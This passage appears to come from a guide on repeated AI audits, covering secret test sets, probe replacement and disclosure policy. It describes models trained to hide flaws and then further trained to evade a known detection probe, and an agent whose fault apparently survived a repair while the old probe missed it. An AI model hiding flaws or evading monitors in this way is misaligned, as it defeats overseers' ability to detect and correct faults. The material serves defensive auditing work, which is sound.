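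The auditor treats the probe as compromised from the day it gives the developer a copy. If the probe flags nothing in the fourth audit, that will be weak evidence that the model is safe. The auditor should still investigate if the probe flags many jobs, because disclosure gave nobody a reason to make it flag more.

### Finding a replacement

A new probe may fail in the same way as the old one, especially if the auditor builds it from the same examples. The auditor can test this before relying on the new probe. The auditor first trains 20 versions of an openly available model, each to hide a flaw, and the old probe detects 16. The auditor then trains all 20 further, until the old probe detects only 4, and checks that they still hide their flaws.

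The auditor tries two candidates on the same 20 models. One uses the old procedure with new examples and detects 5, so it is nearly useless against a model that has learned to avoid the old probe. The other compares the model's activity when it writes a report with its activity when it answers direct questions about the same code, and detects 13. Twenty models give only a rough estimate, but the second candidate clearly depends on somewhat different signs from the old probe. It is ready in June 2028, a month before the fourth audit. If neither candidate had worked, the auditor would have had to tell readers of its report that it could no longer test properly for this fault.

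### The fourth audit

The fourth agent passes 91% of set C and 90% of set D. The auditor has kept the recordings from the third audit, so it can run the new probe on both agents.

| Jobs flagged out of 300 | Third agent, set C | Fourth agent, set D | Typical harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe, known to the developer | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| New probe, still secret | 21 | 12 | 3 |

An auditor with only the old probe would have concluded that the repair had worked. The new probe flags four times as many jobs as it would in a harmless model, so the fault has probably survived in some form. The fall from 21 to 12 may be partly luck (z is about 1.6), so the auditor can't confidently claim that the repair reduced the fault at all. The developer may have unintentionally trained away the sign that the old probe detects.

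The auditor doesn't disclose the new probe yet. It first has engineers examine the 12 jobs and asks the developer what else changed in training. It also needs set E before the next audit, because no unseen items are left. Set E wasn't part of the original shuffle, so it may be harder or easier than the others. To find out, the auditor runs sets D and E on several openly available models on its own computers, so no developer sees set E.

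A program that generates test cases could make running out of secret ones less likely. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) makes its secret cases by changing the numbers in public ones, such as the location of a fault in a power network. Anyone can read how the program works, but only the operator knows the random seed that produces each round. The program keeps a case only if a reference solver can still solve it. Changing the numbers in a test of honesty would often leave the temptation the same, so the auditor would still need people to invent new situations.

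### A checklist

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain how they protect held-out items, refresh them and control access to them over time. An auditor who has done the following can answer:

- Divide the items at random before the first audit, and keep close variants together.
- Set aside separate items for adjusting prompts and settings.
- Agree in the contract who receives what, on which date, and what counts as an emergency.
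- Disclose whole sets or random samples of them, never just the failures.
- Report scores on seen and unseen items separately, with the number of items and the uncertainty.
- Set a retirement date for each set, and list what would retire it sooner.
- Start writing the next set while at least two unused ones remain.
- Budget for replacing any expensive indicator before a finding depends on it.
- Keep old recordings, so that a new indicator has something to compare with.

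### Signs that the plan is failing

If scores rise only on disclosed material, the developer is fixing only the examples it was shown. A single gap between scores on disclosed and undisclosed material may be an accident, as in the second audit. If the gap returns in the next audit, the auditor should disclose less, for instance only types of failure and newly written examples, and should not retest until the developer explains the cause.

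Sets may also run out sooner than planned, because of leaks, extra retests or models released ahead of schedule. M-GATE doesn't rotate its private items, and openly lists this as a remaining weakness. An auditor who has to reuse an old set should likewise disclose the reuse rather than call the set unseen, or run a smaller test on new items and accept a less precise result.

A plan can also fail by disclosing too little. If the developer's staff keep saying they can't reproduce a finding, and the same fault returns in model after model, the auditor is protecting tests that no longer improve safety. The auditor should count how many findings led to a repair that also worked on unseen test items. If hardly any did, it should disclose more, starting with whatever is easiest to replace.
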